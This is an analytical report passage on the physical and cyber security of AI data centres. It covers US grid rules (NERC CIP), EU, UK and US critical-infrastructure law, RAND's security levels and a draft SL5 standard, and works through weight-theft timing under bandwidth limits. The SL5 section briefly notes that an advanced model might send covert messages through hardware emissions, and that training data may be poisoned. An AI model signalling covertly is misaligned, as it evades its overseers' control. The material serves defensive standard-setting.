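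Each requirement has a risk factor, based on how much harm a violation could do, and a set of severity levels, based on how far the company fell short. Both guide the size of any penalty. The legal maximum is above $1.5 million per violation per day, but companies report many violations themselves, and minor ones usually end with a correction and no fine. In 2019 NERC imposed one of the largest penalties to date, $10 million for 127 violations of the CIP standards.

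This regime sets specific requirements, obliges companies to have evidence that they comply, and uses independent assessors who can recommend penalties. Most evidence about data centres lacks these features. The regime's main weakness is that audits mostly test records, so a company can have excellent records for a firewall that a skilled attacker could get through. FERC also had concerns about the phrase "per system capability", which appears in several of the new virtualization standards and allows a company to exempt equipment that cannot meet a requirement. Under the older wording, the company generally needed its regional body's approval for an exception.

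Outsiders see very little of the compliance results. NERC withheld the names of the companies in the 2019 case, and since 2020 NERC and FERC have kept each CIP penalty filing entirely confidential. The public can check whether a company is on the registry but not whether it passed its last audit.

### Why a data centre was only a customer

The CIP standards protect the bulk electric system, NERC's working term for the bulk power system. In 2008, NERC's definition covered power stations, transmission lines and related equipment, generally at 100 kilovolts or above. It generally excluded lines that carried power from a single source only to customers, and regional organisations settled the details.

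In 2010, FERC ordered NERC to write a more uniform definition of the bulk electric system, and it approved one in *Revisions to Electric Reliability Organization Definition of Bulk Electric System* (2012). In March 2014 it accepted a further revision, NERC's *Project 2010-17 Definition of Bulk Electric System (Phase 2)*, which is the version described here. The definition covers all transmission equipment that operates at 100 kV or more and all power sources connected at that level, with specific additions and exclusions.

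A generator connected at 100 kV or more counts if its rating exceeds 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA), or if the whole plant's exceeds 75 MVA. MVA is a measure of electrical capacity that equals megawatts when voltage and current are in step. A plant of any size counts if the transmission operator has designated it to restart the grid after a blackout.

The definition applies to transmission and power sources, not to demand, so a data centre's servers, batteries and chillers fall outside it whatever their size. The high-voltage line into the site is usually excluded too, because NERC excludes a line that branches off the network at one point and only serves load. A campus with several connections can use a similar exclusion if its lines run below 300 kV, power flows only inward and the lines are not part of a major transfer route.

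A separate exclusion, E2, covers generators on the customer's side of the meter that supply all or part of the customer's demand. It has two conditions. The first is that "the net capacity provided to the BES does not exceed 75 MVA". The second is that the generators or the site have standby, back-up and maintenance power for when the generators are unavailable. That power must come from a balancing authority (the body that matches supply and demand in an area), under a binding agreement with a generator owner or operator, or on terms the relevant regulator has approved.

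NERC's *Bulk Electric System Definition Reference Document* (2014), non-binding guidance by the engineers who drafted the definition, explains how to measure condition (i). The test uses the flow out of the site rather than the size of the generators, based on hourly meter readings over the latest 12 months. Exports above 75 MVA do not count against the site if the balancing authority directed them. In one example, a 150 MVA industrial plant that uses 100 MVA and exports 50 MVA is excluded, while in another, a plant that exports 100 MVA is not.

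Diesel backup generators therefore rarely qualify as part of the bulk electric system. The 34 generators in the earlier 100 MW example total 102 MW, which is more than 75 MVA, but they export no power and the site has ordinary grid service.

### A 400 MW plant, worked through

Suppose an AI campus has eight 50 MW gas turbines connected at 138 kV, and nobody has designated the plant as essential to the grid or as a restart resource. If 1 MW is counted as 1 MVA for simplicity, each turbine is above the 20 MVA threshold and the plant's 400 MVA total is far above the 75 MVA threshold. The turbines therefore belong to the bulk electric system unless exclusion E2 applies.

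| Arrangement | Part of the bulk electric system? | Who has to register for the turbines | CIP duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports never exceed 50 MVA, with standby service | No | Nobody | None |
| Exports never exceed 50 MVA, without standby service | Yes | The turbines' owner and operator | Low-impact rules for the turbine controls |
| Exports reach 200 MVA | Yes | The turbines' owner and operator | Low-impact rules for the turbine controls |
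| No grid connection | Almost certainly not | Nobody | None |

With exports of 50 MVA, whether the turbines come under NERC's rules depends on condition (ii). An ordinary standby contract on terms approved by the state regulator would satisfy it. But a developer in a hurry might accept a connection that lets it sell spare power but doesn't guarantee it any when the turbines fail. The turbines would then come under NERC's rules, even though the flow through the meter was the same. If the utility promised standby power but could withdraw it whenever the grid was short, the outcome is less clear and would probably depend on the contract.

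When exports reach 200 MVA, the site no longer meets condition (i) and loses its exclusion, even with the standby contract in place. The owner registers as a generator owner, and the company that runs the turbines registers as a generator operator. If an energy company fills both roles, the AI developer next door still has no duties. Since 400 MW is below 1,500 MW, the turbine controls are low impact, and the registered companies must follow CIP-003 and other reliability standards for generators. The 138 kV line that connects the turbines to the grid also loses its exclusion. The rules still don't cover the chiller and UPS controllers, because they are not part of the power plant. If the 200 MVA flowed only when the balancing authority directed it, for example in an emergency, the site would keep its exclusion.

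The off-grid plant seems to fall outside NERC's authority because it connects to nothing outside its own fence. That authority comes from the Federal Power Act. FERC's *Revision to Electric Reliability Organization Definition of Bulk Electric System* quotes the Act's definition of the bulk power system, which refers to an "interconnected electric energy transmission network" and the generation needed to keep it reliable. The plant's internal 138 kV lines do match the opening words of the bulk electric system definition, and the plant could not meet condition (ii) because it has no standby service from outside. If it is outside NERC's authority, the site would still need environmental and other permits, but no grid regulator would check who could log in to its turbines.

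As a result, the off-grid site has no CIP duties, even though it depends completely on its turbines and would be harmed most by a successful attack on them. The site that exports 200 MVA has some CIP duties, although it could fall back on the grid.

### When one customer is as large as a power station

The result fits the purpose of the rules, which is to prevent a failure at one company from causing blackouts elsewhere, not to protect the customer. NERC's guidance justifies E2 because such a plant sends little power to the grid and somebody is obliged to support the site when the plant is unavailable. If a factory loses its own power without affecting anyone else, the loss is a matter for the factory and its insurers.

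E2 was drafted with factories in mind. Its guidance mentions refineries, paper mills and steel mills, where one plant often produces both electricity and steam, and says that the factory's electrical demand "does not exist without steam". If the plant fails, the steam stops and much of the factory stops with it, so the net change on the grid is modest.

An AI data centre is different because its chips need electricity but no steam, so they can keep drawing power after the turbines fail. If the 400 MW site is using 350 MW and exporting 50 MW when its turbines trip, and the computers stay connected, it goes from supplying 50 MW to drawing 350 MW. For the grid, this is the same as losing a 400 MW power station. The standby contract means somebody has planned to supply the energy, but it does not prevent an intruder from causing the failure on the hottest afternoon of the year, when the grid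 has the least spare capacity.

The opposite could also happen, with a fault disconnecting the computers while the turbines keep running. Up to 400 MW would then flow out until an operator or automatic controls reduced the turbines' output. If this took two minutes and the site exported 50 MW for the rest of the hour, the hourly meter would record an average of about 62 MW, and the site would still meet the 75 MVA condition. Hourly averages can reasonably show whether a plant is in the business of selling power, but they are a poor guide to how suddenly it could disturb the grid.

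Sites with no generators of their own raise a similar problem. A grid has to keep supply and demand in balance from moment to moment, so suddenly losing a large customer disrupts it much as losing a power station does, but with too much supply instead of too little. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, puts the demand that tripped in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026 at 3.8 GW, higher than the roughly 3,000 MW that Henry reported. Either figure is at least twice the 1,500 MW at which a power station's shared controls become medium impact. The event involved many sites and began with a line fault, so it is evidence that losing this much demand matters, but not that a hacker could cause the loss.

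The CIP standards already treat control over demand as dangerous in one case. A utility's automatic system for disconnecting 300 MW of customers is rated medium impact and carries all the duties in the middle column of the table. The building controls at a one-gigawatt data centre have no rating, even though they could drop more than three times as much demand, for instance if an intruder stopped the cooling. This difference is hard to defend on engineering grounds. The likeliest explanation is that hardly any single customer was that large when NERC wrote the criteria.

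A NERC working group concluded against leaving the boundary where it is in NERC's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026). Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* reports that the group found several high-impact risks from large loads that the companies already on the registry could not adequately address. The case for keeping the boundary is that utilities can write security and performance terms into the contract when a site connects, and they know the local network better than a national regulator does. The group also said that one 500 MW load may pose a greater risk than several of 100 MW. That is probably right for accidents at a single site, but a deliberate attack on five sites with the same supplier's software could be just as bad. FERC accepted this argument for low-impact power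 plants.

NERC has since proposed to register large data centres, and Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC submitted the proposal to FERC in November 2026. Registration could eventually extend rules like CIP to the controls that can cut a site's electricity demand. It would not make NERC responsible for protecting AI models, because the theft of a developer's weights does not change the site's demand and so does not affect the grid.

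## Data centres as critical infrastructure in Europe, Britain and the United States, 2022 to 2026

Grid regulators care about data centres mainly because they can disturb other people's electricity supply. Governments may also want to regulate them because hospitals, banks and public offices stop working when they fail. The European Union has regulated them for this reason since 2022, through a law that binds its member states. Britain gave data centres a special status in 2024 and then introduced a bill to attach duties to it. The United States does not include data centres in its list of critical sectors, and the detailed rules for its incident-reporting law are unfinished.

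The table compares the main law in each place. The American column describes the rule proposed in April 2024, and the final version may differ.

| | EU: NIS2 | UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | US: CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding, through national laws due in October 2024 | Bill, sent to the House of Lords in June 2026 | Act of 2022, with the final rule under White House review since October 1, 2026 |
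| Who is covered | Providers with at least 50 staff, or with turnover and balance sheet both above €10 million | Sites with at least 1 MW of computing equipment, or 10 MW if only the owner uses them | Companies in 16 sectors that exceed the federal small-business limit, and some smaller ones |
| Security duties | Manage risks from all hazards, including loss of power | Take appropriate and proportionate measures | None beyond reporting and keeping records |
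| Incident reports | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | Notification in 24 hours, report in 72 | 72 hours for incidents, 24 for ransom payments |
| Regulator | An authority in each member state | The technology department and Ofcom, the communications regulator | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency |
| Maximum penalty | At least €10 million or 2 percent of world turnover for the larger companies, €7 million or 1.4 percent for the rest | £17 million or 4 percent of world turnover for most serious breaches | No set fine, but CISA can issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to enforce it |

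Where the table gives a sum and a percentage, the higher one applies.

### Europe makes power supply a legal duty

NIS2 is the EU's second directive on the security of network and information systems. The first, from 2016, covered cloud services but not data centres as such. NIS2 lists providers of data-centre services under "digital infrastructure", alongside cloud companies and internet exchanges. Many member states were late to pass the national laws that put it into effect. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that their legislation was incomplete, and Germany's came into force only that December.

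A company's size affects how closely the regulator supervises it. Companies with at least 250 staff, or with turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million, are classed as "essential", and smaller ones as "important". The regulator can inspect essential companies even when nothing appears to be wrong, but it acts on important ones only when it has evidence of a breach. A 100 MW site may employ only a few dozen people, but its rental income would probably make the owner essential.

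The operator has to manage risks to all the systems it uses for its operations or services. NIS2 defines these systems to include any device that processes digital data under a program, which seems to cover the controllers of chillers and generators. A landlord therefore could not exclude its cooling pumps, although it can exclude them from the scope of a SOC 2 report.

Commission Regulation 2024/2690, of October 2024, sets out the details for data centres, cloud companies and several other digital businesses. Its section on supporting utilities requires operators to protect their facilities from failures of electricity, water, ventilation and cooling. They must consider redundant supplies, and monitor and test the power and temperature control that their service needs. They must also arrange contracts for emergency supplies, such as generator fuel. The EU rule is stronger on this last point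 than an Uptime tier award, which does not show whether a supplier has agreed to refill the tanks.

But the regulation sets no minimum number of hours, and it qualifies these duties with the words "where appropriate". An operator that considers a duty inappropriate must document its reasons. A European site built like Microsoft's Fairwater, without generators for its GPUs, could presumably comply by recording that the local grid is reliable and that a training run can restart from a checkpoint. The strength of the rule therefore depends on whether the regulator has staff who can judge those reasons.

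The same regulation defines which incidents a data-centre provider has to report. They include a complete loss of service at a site, however short, and reduced service for more than an hour. The cause does not have to be an attack. If a storm cuts the grid supply and the generators fail to start, the provider has to warn the authorities within 24 hours. A breach of physical access to the site must also be reported, even if the servers keep running.

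The EU adopted the Critical Entities Resilience Directive on the same day as NIS2, to deal with physical threats such as floods and sabotage. It gave member states until July 17, 2026 to identify the critical entities in 11 sectors, including digital infrastructure. In most sectors, a critical entity has to assess its risks, write a resilience plan and report serious disruptions within 24 hours. Digital infrastructure is exempt from these duties because NIS2 already covers its physical security. A data centre's fences and fuel tanks therefore come mostly under a cybersecurity law, although member states can add rules of their own. For a data-centre company, the main effect of being identified as critical is that it becomes "essential" under NIS2 whatever its size.

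### What the EU's energy reports leave out

A separate EU scheme collects electricity data from data centres, but its purpose is energy efficiency. Under the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 Commission regulation, sites with at least 500 kW of computing equipment must report to a European database by May 15 each year. Sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt.

Operators report the power demand of their computing equipment, the energy that the equipment and the whole site consumed, and how much of it was renewable. They also report on water, waste heat and any services they provide to the grid, including the battery capacity they make available.

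Operators state how redundant their electrical systems are, but not how many backup generators they own, how much fuel they store, or when the generators last carried the full load. A redundancy label such as N+1 reveals little because it can describe quite different layouts. The battery capacity offered to the grid does not show how long the batteries would keep the servers running.

The database publishes only combined figures for each country and for the EU. Owners also have to publish much of the information themselves, but the directive lets them withhold trade secrets. A member state could use the reports to identify sites large enough to be worth visiting, but not to check whether a site would keep running through a two-day blackout.

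### Britain designates first and legislates later

In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, a status that water and energy supply already had. It set up a team of officials to watch for threats and coordinate emergency responses, and promised operators closer support from the National Cyber Security Centre. The designation did not set a security standard, require anyone to report incidents, or create powers to inspect or fine operators.

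Those powers would come from the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), introduced that November. Clause 4 would regulate data centres as essential services under rules dating from 2018. *Regulating data centres*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, describes this as bringing the designation "to life". A UK government factsheet justifies the change by noting that 28 percent of British businesses, and 62 percent of large ones, rely on data-centre services. It also cites a hospital trust that had to spend an unplanned £1.4 million on technology after a disruption.

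The bill measures a data centre's size by the rated load of its computing equipment, not the site's total demand. At a power usage effectiveness of 1.3, a site drawing 100 MW in total would have about 77 MW of computing load, well above both thresholds. The lower threshold, 1 MW, would cover a fairly modest commercial hall.

Operators would have to notify their regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and submit a fuller report within 72 hours. Mondaq's *UK to update cyber security regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* adds that data-centre operators would also have to alert customers who may be affected. An AI developer renting a hall could therefore learn of an intrusion on the building network that its landlord's audit report did not mention. Neighbours and the general public would have no right to be notified.

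The bill does not set a minimum period of backup power. Any minimum would have to come from later regulations or a code of practice. Gowling WLG expects the technology department to write new codes before operators have to comply. Mondaq's *Major changes to UK cyber legislation* calls the bill a much more limited overhaul than NIS2, although some of its changes mirror those in NIS2.

It also covers "large load controllers", companies that can remotely control at least 300 MW of demand from smart appliances such as car chargers. A data centre controlling 300 MW of its own demand would not count as a load controller, which leaves the same gap as in the NERC CIP standards.

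The House of Commons debated the final amendments on June 16, 2026. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that members voted 255 to 77 against requiring a strategy on foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology. According to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026), the bill went to the House of Lords the next day. The government intends to bring the data-centre duties into force through secondary legislation, so royal assent alone would not start them.

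### Whether America's list already includes data centres

Two American think tanks disagree about the status of data centres under a 2024 White House memorandum. New America writes that the memorandum "designated data centers as a critical part of U.S. infrastructure". American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) says that the industry lacks a designation under it.

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), known as NSM-22, names 16 sectors, including energy, financial services, communications and information technology, and assigns each sector one or two lead agencies. Data centres are not one of the 16, so the American Security Project is right that they have no designation of their own.

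But a site can be critical infrastructure without having a sector named after it. The memorandum uses a definition from a 2001 law, which covers systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A large cloud site could meet that test, most naturally as part of the information technology sector. New America's wording is therefore too strong, because some data centres probably do fall within the existing sectors.

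Later orders have not changed the list of sectors. President Trump ordered a review of NSM-22 in March 2025, but Johnson (2026) still counted 16 sectors in August 2026 in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Executive Order 14318, from July 2025, speeds up permits for large data centres without making them a sector. A year later, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed a replacement for a framework that the administration had eliminated in 2025, but a proposal of that kind does not add a sector either (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*).

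The memorandum also provides for a list of "systemically important entities" whose failure could have cascading national effects. Regulators are supposed to consider this list when they apply security requirements. It could include an AI company, but it is secret, so outsiders cannot learn from it which sites the government regards as vital.

### An incident-reporting law without its final rule

Organisations in a critical infrastructure sector may soon have at least one duty, to report cyber incidents. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022, required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, to write the rule. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline. The rule was still pending at the White House on November 10, 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).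 For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and others can do so voluntarily.

Once the rule takes effect, a covered company will have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. The proposed rule covers any company in the 16 sectors that is too large to count as a small business, which for hosting companies means average annual receipts above $40 million. A company that rents out a 100 MW site would probably exceed that limit, and would then have to report incidents if CISA counts it as part of the information technology sector.

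The final scope may be narrower. Many commenters on the proposal asked CISA to cover fewer companies and align the rule with other federal reporting duties. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes possible signs of the agency's thinking in meetings CISA held that June. But the text sent to the White House is not public, and the law firm Wiley says in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that it is unclear how far CISA changed the proposal.

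CIRCIA also covers less than the European rule because it applies only to unauthorised interference with computers. An operator would have to report an intruder stopping the cooling pumps if the effects were substantial, but not generators failing to start because of flat batteries, even if the site were down for a day. CISA could therefore learn a lot about attacks on data centres but very little about their backup power.

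### The case for a seventeenth sector

The American Security Project wants to make AI data centres the seventeenth US critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge. It counts more than 440 public-sector uses of AI whose outputs are the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security, and argues that interrupting the computing could therefore disrupt the government. Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, so the danger is real.

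It then points to gaps in the rules. Federal law does not generally require background checks for people who work at AI data centres. FedRAMP's physical security requirements do not cover the commercial sites that private infrastructure companies use. A data centre also depends on water and electricity companies whose regulators rarely deal with one another. The project found no federal body responsible for the link between water systems and data centres, although a failed water supply can stop a data centre's cooling.

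It proposes minimum standards for cyber and physical security, CIRCIA reporting for designated sites, and a permanent group of agencies to map dependencies and run joint exercises. The president could create the sector by amending or replacing NSM-22. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, made a broader proposal in August 2026. Johnson reports that the sector it proposed would also include model weights, chips and the platforms that serve models to users.

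Supporters of designation can point to some practical benefits. It gives companies access to federal threat intelligence, help after an incident and security software, often free of charge. The largest AI companies can afford their own software, so they would probably benefit most from the intelligence.

The most serious objection is that designating a sector gives no one the power to regulate it. The memorandum directs agencies to develop requirements "consistent with their authorities", which means under powers that Congress has already given them. The law firm Freshfields reads it the same way. The Federal Power Act, for example, requires electricity companies to follow NERC CIP, and would do so even if the list of sectors did not exist. The American Security Project goes further than the memorandum when it writes that lead agencies have authority to set minimum security requirements.

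The White House seems to have recognised the problem, since NSM-22 gave agencies 270 days to report which powers they lacked and suggest legislation. The deadline was January 25, 2025, five days after the administration changed. Britain's experience was similar, in that designating data centres as critical infrastructure brought help for operators, but imposing duties on them required a bill.

Designation could also worsen the overlap it is meant to fix. A cloud company may already belong to the information technology and communications sectors, and to the defence sector if it has military contracts. DHS leads the first two, so putting a new sector under CISA, a DHS agency, would leave the same department in charge. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told Johnson that he expects the government to cover frontier models one day, perhaps through an existing sector. He also predicted a turf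 war over who would lead. The space and cloud industries have asked for their own sectors, and if both got them, a single AI site might have to deal with several lead agencies.

The cost is difficult to judge. The American Security Project calls for an extra $2 billion for cyber and physical defences by 2030, and at least $500 billion for computing capacity. Its source for the $2 billion is a commercial guide to data centre construction costs, which is weak support for an estimate of national security spending. The $500 billion would mostly pay for more data centres, many of which the industry may build anyway. Neither figure shows what a security standard would cost one operator.

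CISA's own capacity is another constraint. Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly to prevent the 'worst that could happen'*, reports that the agency lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the Trump administration. DHS has promised to refill about 600 posts, and in September 2026 some 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances. With staffing at this level, CISA could fairly easily add data centres to a mailing list for threat warnings, but would find it much harder to inspect their generators.

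Designation seems to offer minor benefits. It would settle whom an operator should call in an emergency and could clarify who must report under CIRCIA. The minimum standards are the valuable part of the proposal, and they would probably need an act of Congress.

### Telling an AI site from a web host

NIS2, the British bill and CIRCIA do not use frontier AI as a category, so a 100 MW site that trains a frontier model could have the same duties as a neighbouring site of the same size that hosts online shops. A site's duties depend more on who uses the building than on whether it trains frontier models.

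NIS2's category of data-centre services covers a landlord that rents out a data hall, whoever the tenant is, but leaves out sites that a company runs for its own purposes. A developer that trained models in its own building and sold no online service would fall outside the category. Most frontier developers sell access to their models, which may make them cloud providers under the directive's broad definition. Their duties would then extend to the systems they use for their operations, which could include the training cluster.

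Britain's bill would directly cover a private training campus, because it sets a 10 MW threshold for own-use sites and any serious frontier site would meet it. The bill may be narrower than NIS2 overall, but it is clearer about whether the sites that matter most for AI are covered.

European regulators can still require more of the AI site, since NIS2 calls for measures in proportion to the harm an incident could do. A regulator might decide that frontier model weights need stronger protection than a shop's product photographs, but the directive doesn't require this, and regulators in two countries could reach different conclusions. The rules cover theft of the weights more clearly. Under the Commission's 2024 regulation, an incident that could expose a covered company's own trade secrets is significant, so a developer would probably have to report the theft even if the service never stopped.

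In the United States, Executive Order 14318 defines an AI data-centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load dedicated to AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data. The American Security Project proposes using this threshold to decide which sites to designate. The order offers faster permits but imposes no security duties. A megawatt threshold would also miss a 60 MW site that served a frontier model to users, even though a thief could copy the same weights there.

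The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by regulating the model. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duty falls on the developer even if another company owns the building. But the Act does not define "adequate", and a defence that would stop a criminal gang might not stop a foreign intelligence service.

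## Security levels and standards for frontier AI sites, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act's duty to provide "adequate" cybersecurity would be easier to apply if the Act specified which attackers the defences have to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), examines how someone might steal a frontier model's weights and what it would take to prevent the theft. Later documents use the report's scale to specify which attackers a site must be able to stop.

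RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 methods of attack, from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the site, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. They then estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method. The five security levels (SL1 to SL5) correspond to the five classes of attacker.

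| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder, and two independent layers of security |
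| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network for stored weights, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, and eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Cooling equipment first appears at SL3, where RAND expects a developer to monitor and secure its whole supply chain, including air conditioners.

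The levels are less exact than the numbering suggests. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A developer's claim to have reached SL4 therefore depends on its judgement of potential attackers as well as on the measures it has adopted.

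RAND's scale also covers only the theft of weights, not the integrity or availability of models, so a site could in principle reach SL5 without backup batteries.

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended creating new technical standards for "high-security AI data centers", as quoted in *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) from ANSI, the body that coordinates US voluntary standards. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), were to lead the work together with industry. The plan imposes no duty on companies, and the recommendation does not specify how secure a "high-security" site must be.

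### The SL5 draft and its attacker

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding proposed standard so far. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, is a preliminary draft with no legal force. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, although being listed does not imply endorsement.

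The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 specialists whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The attacker can work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, using infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The draft is mainly meant for a developer close to fully automating its own AI research. Such a developer's model may be worth more for internal research than for sale to customers, and a site with few outside users is much easier to isolate.

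In *Security*, a May 2025 talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, a leader of the SL5 effort estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. This was a personal estimate, since developers had not stated their levels publicly. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 project, says on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that developers are likely to automate AI research before they reach SL5 unless they change course.

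Version 0.1 starts with the items that take longest to prepare, because the task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Six months is enough to change a password policy, but not to put up a shielded building or design a new chip. Chipmakers have to include security features before they finalise a design, so developers have to ask for them before then. The draft leaves most ordinary controls for later versions. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, an approach the Foundation for American Innovation also recommends.

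*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, which consulted 21 experts, recommends a different order, in which a standard starts from current best practice and develops in phases. The two approaches are compatible. RAND advises developers to put mature controls in place at one level before spending heavily on the next, but to start early on slow items if they need to climb several levels within a few years. However, a company designing a hall now has to decide whether to pay for shielding based on a first draft.

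### Isolation, construction and staff

The draft's central requirement is that the developer train models and use them internally on a network with no connection to the outside world. This network can include several sites, including offices, joined by encrypted links. Each link needs two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

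This network contains smaller networks, called "weight enclaves", for the machines that handle the weights directly. Each enclave must fit within one facility. Only signed and tested code may run there, and researchers cannot write and run code interactively. Experiments designed by a model run outside the enclave in a confined environment. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave per second, and larger transfers must use encrypted physical media.

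The construction rules draw on Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US government's standard for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Everything on the isolated network must be inside a "Red Zone", whose walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. The draft forbids windows unless a safety code requires them. Each entrance must have interlocking doors to control entry, and guards must respond to alarms within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the material is stored.

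The barrier also has to stay intact where power cables, cooling pipes and fire-suppression pipes pass through it. This takes much more work in a 100 MW computer hall than in an office, which is a good reason to settle the design before construction.

Radio shielding must keep the equipment's emissions inside the Red Zone. Racks that process protected models also need their own shielding, which must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The task force wants the racks shielded as well partly because an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions.

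Power cables can also leak information, because the current a chip draws changes with the calculations it performs. The draft requires dedicated power conditioning equipment, which filters the supply so that a spy cannot analyse this pattern from the line outside. An ordinary UPS is not a substitute, because it protects the servers from grid disturbances but the power it draws still broadly follows their load.

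The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the top two levels also require interviews with the applicants and their references. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

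### How long a stolen model would take to leave

The limit on outgoing data works because frontier models are very large files. RAND puts their weights in the terabytes, while *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts them at hundreds of gigabytes or more. The SL5 draft sets no figure for the limit because the right one depends on the model's size and how long the developer wants a theft to take.

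If the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, copying them out at a limit of one million bits a second would take about 185 days. The table repeats the calculation for other assumed limits. It also shows how much text the same connection could carry if tokens, the word fragments in which models produce text, took up four bytes each.

| Assumed limit | Time for 2 terabytes to leave | Text it could carry |
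|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 31 million tokens a second |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 310,000 tokens a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 31,000 tokens a second |
| 100 kilobits a second | 5.1 years | 3,100 tokens a second |

A connection of one megabit a second could send text to about 600 people at once, at 50 tokens a second each, which might be enough for an internal research team. A public service with a million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits a second, and a thief using that whole connection could steal the weights in under three hours.

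Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Given these figures, each side could be right about a different kind of site. MIRI reports that such limits are already part of Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards for its more capable models.

A thief could also take the model in less than 185 days. Storing each of its numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the time to 46 days, though this would lower the model's quality somewhat. If five enclaves held the same model and the thief also took a fifth from each, the time would fall to about nine days. The developer therefore has to set one limit for all copies combined. If monitoring forced the thief to hide in a tenth of the permitted traffic, the theft would take about three months even with both methods.

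The limit does little to protect smaller secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which adapts the five levels to research ideas, points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

The rule also makes recovery harder for an operator that keeps spare checkpoints at a second site. Sending one 2-terabyte copy at one megabit a second would take half a year, so the operator would have to send it by courier on encrypted media. Training across several sites is harder still, because the sites have to exchange results throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some forms of training might manage with a daily exchange of physical media, but they call this speculative and accept that the rule may make multi-site training infeasible.

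### What the SL5 draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues list three main uncertainties. They do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether even several encryption devices can protect a long-distance link against a leading state. The third is that training data from outside may contain material designed to corrupt a model. The draft requires developers to hold this data in a separate area for screening, but the best screening available cannot reliably detect the work of a sophisticated attacker.

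The hardware may not be ready either. The draft requires accelerators that can protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of these protections depend on the server's main processor, and manufacturers' security promises generally exclude physical attacks.

The most important open question for assurance is who decides whether a site passes. Under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager makes that decision, instead of the government officials who approve rooms for classified work. The draft's appendix includes the question of whether such self-certification is meaningful. It is weak by the test of independence set out earlier, because the assessor works for the company that wants to use the building. Many of the requirements, including the rack shielding and the two encryption devices, are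 specific enough to test, so an outside assessor could check them if the developer allowed it.

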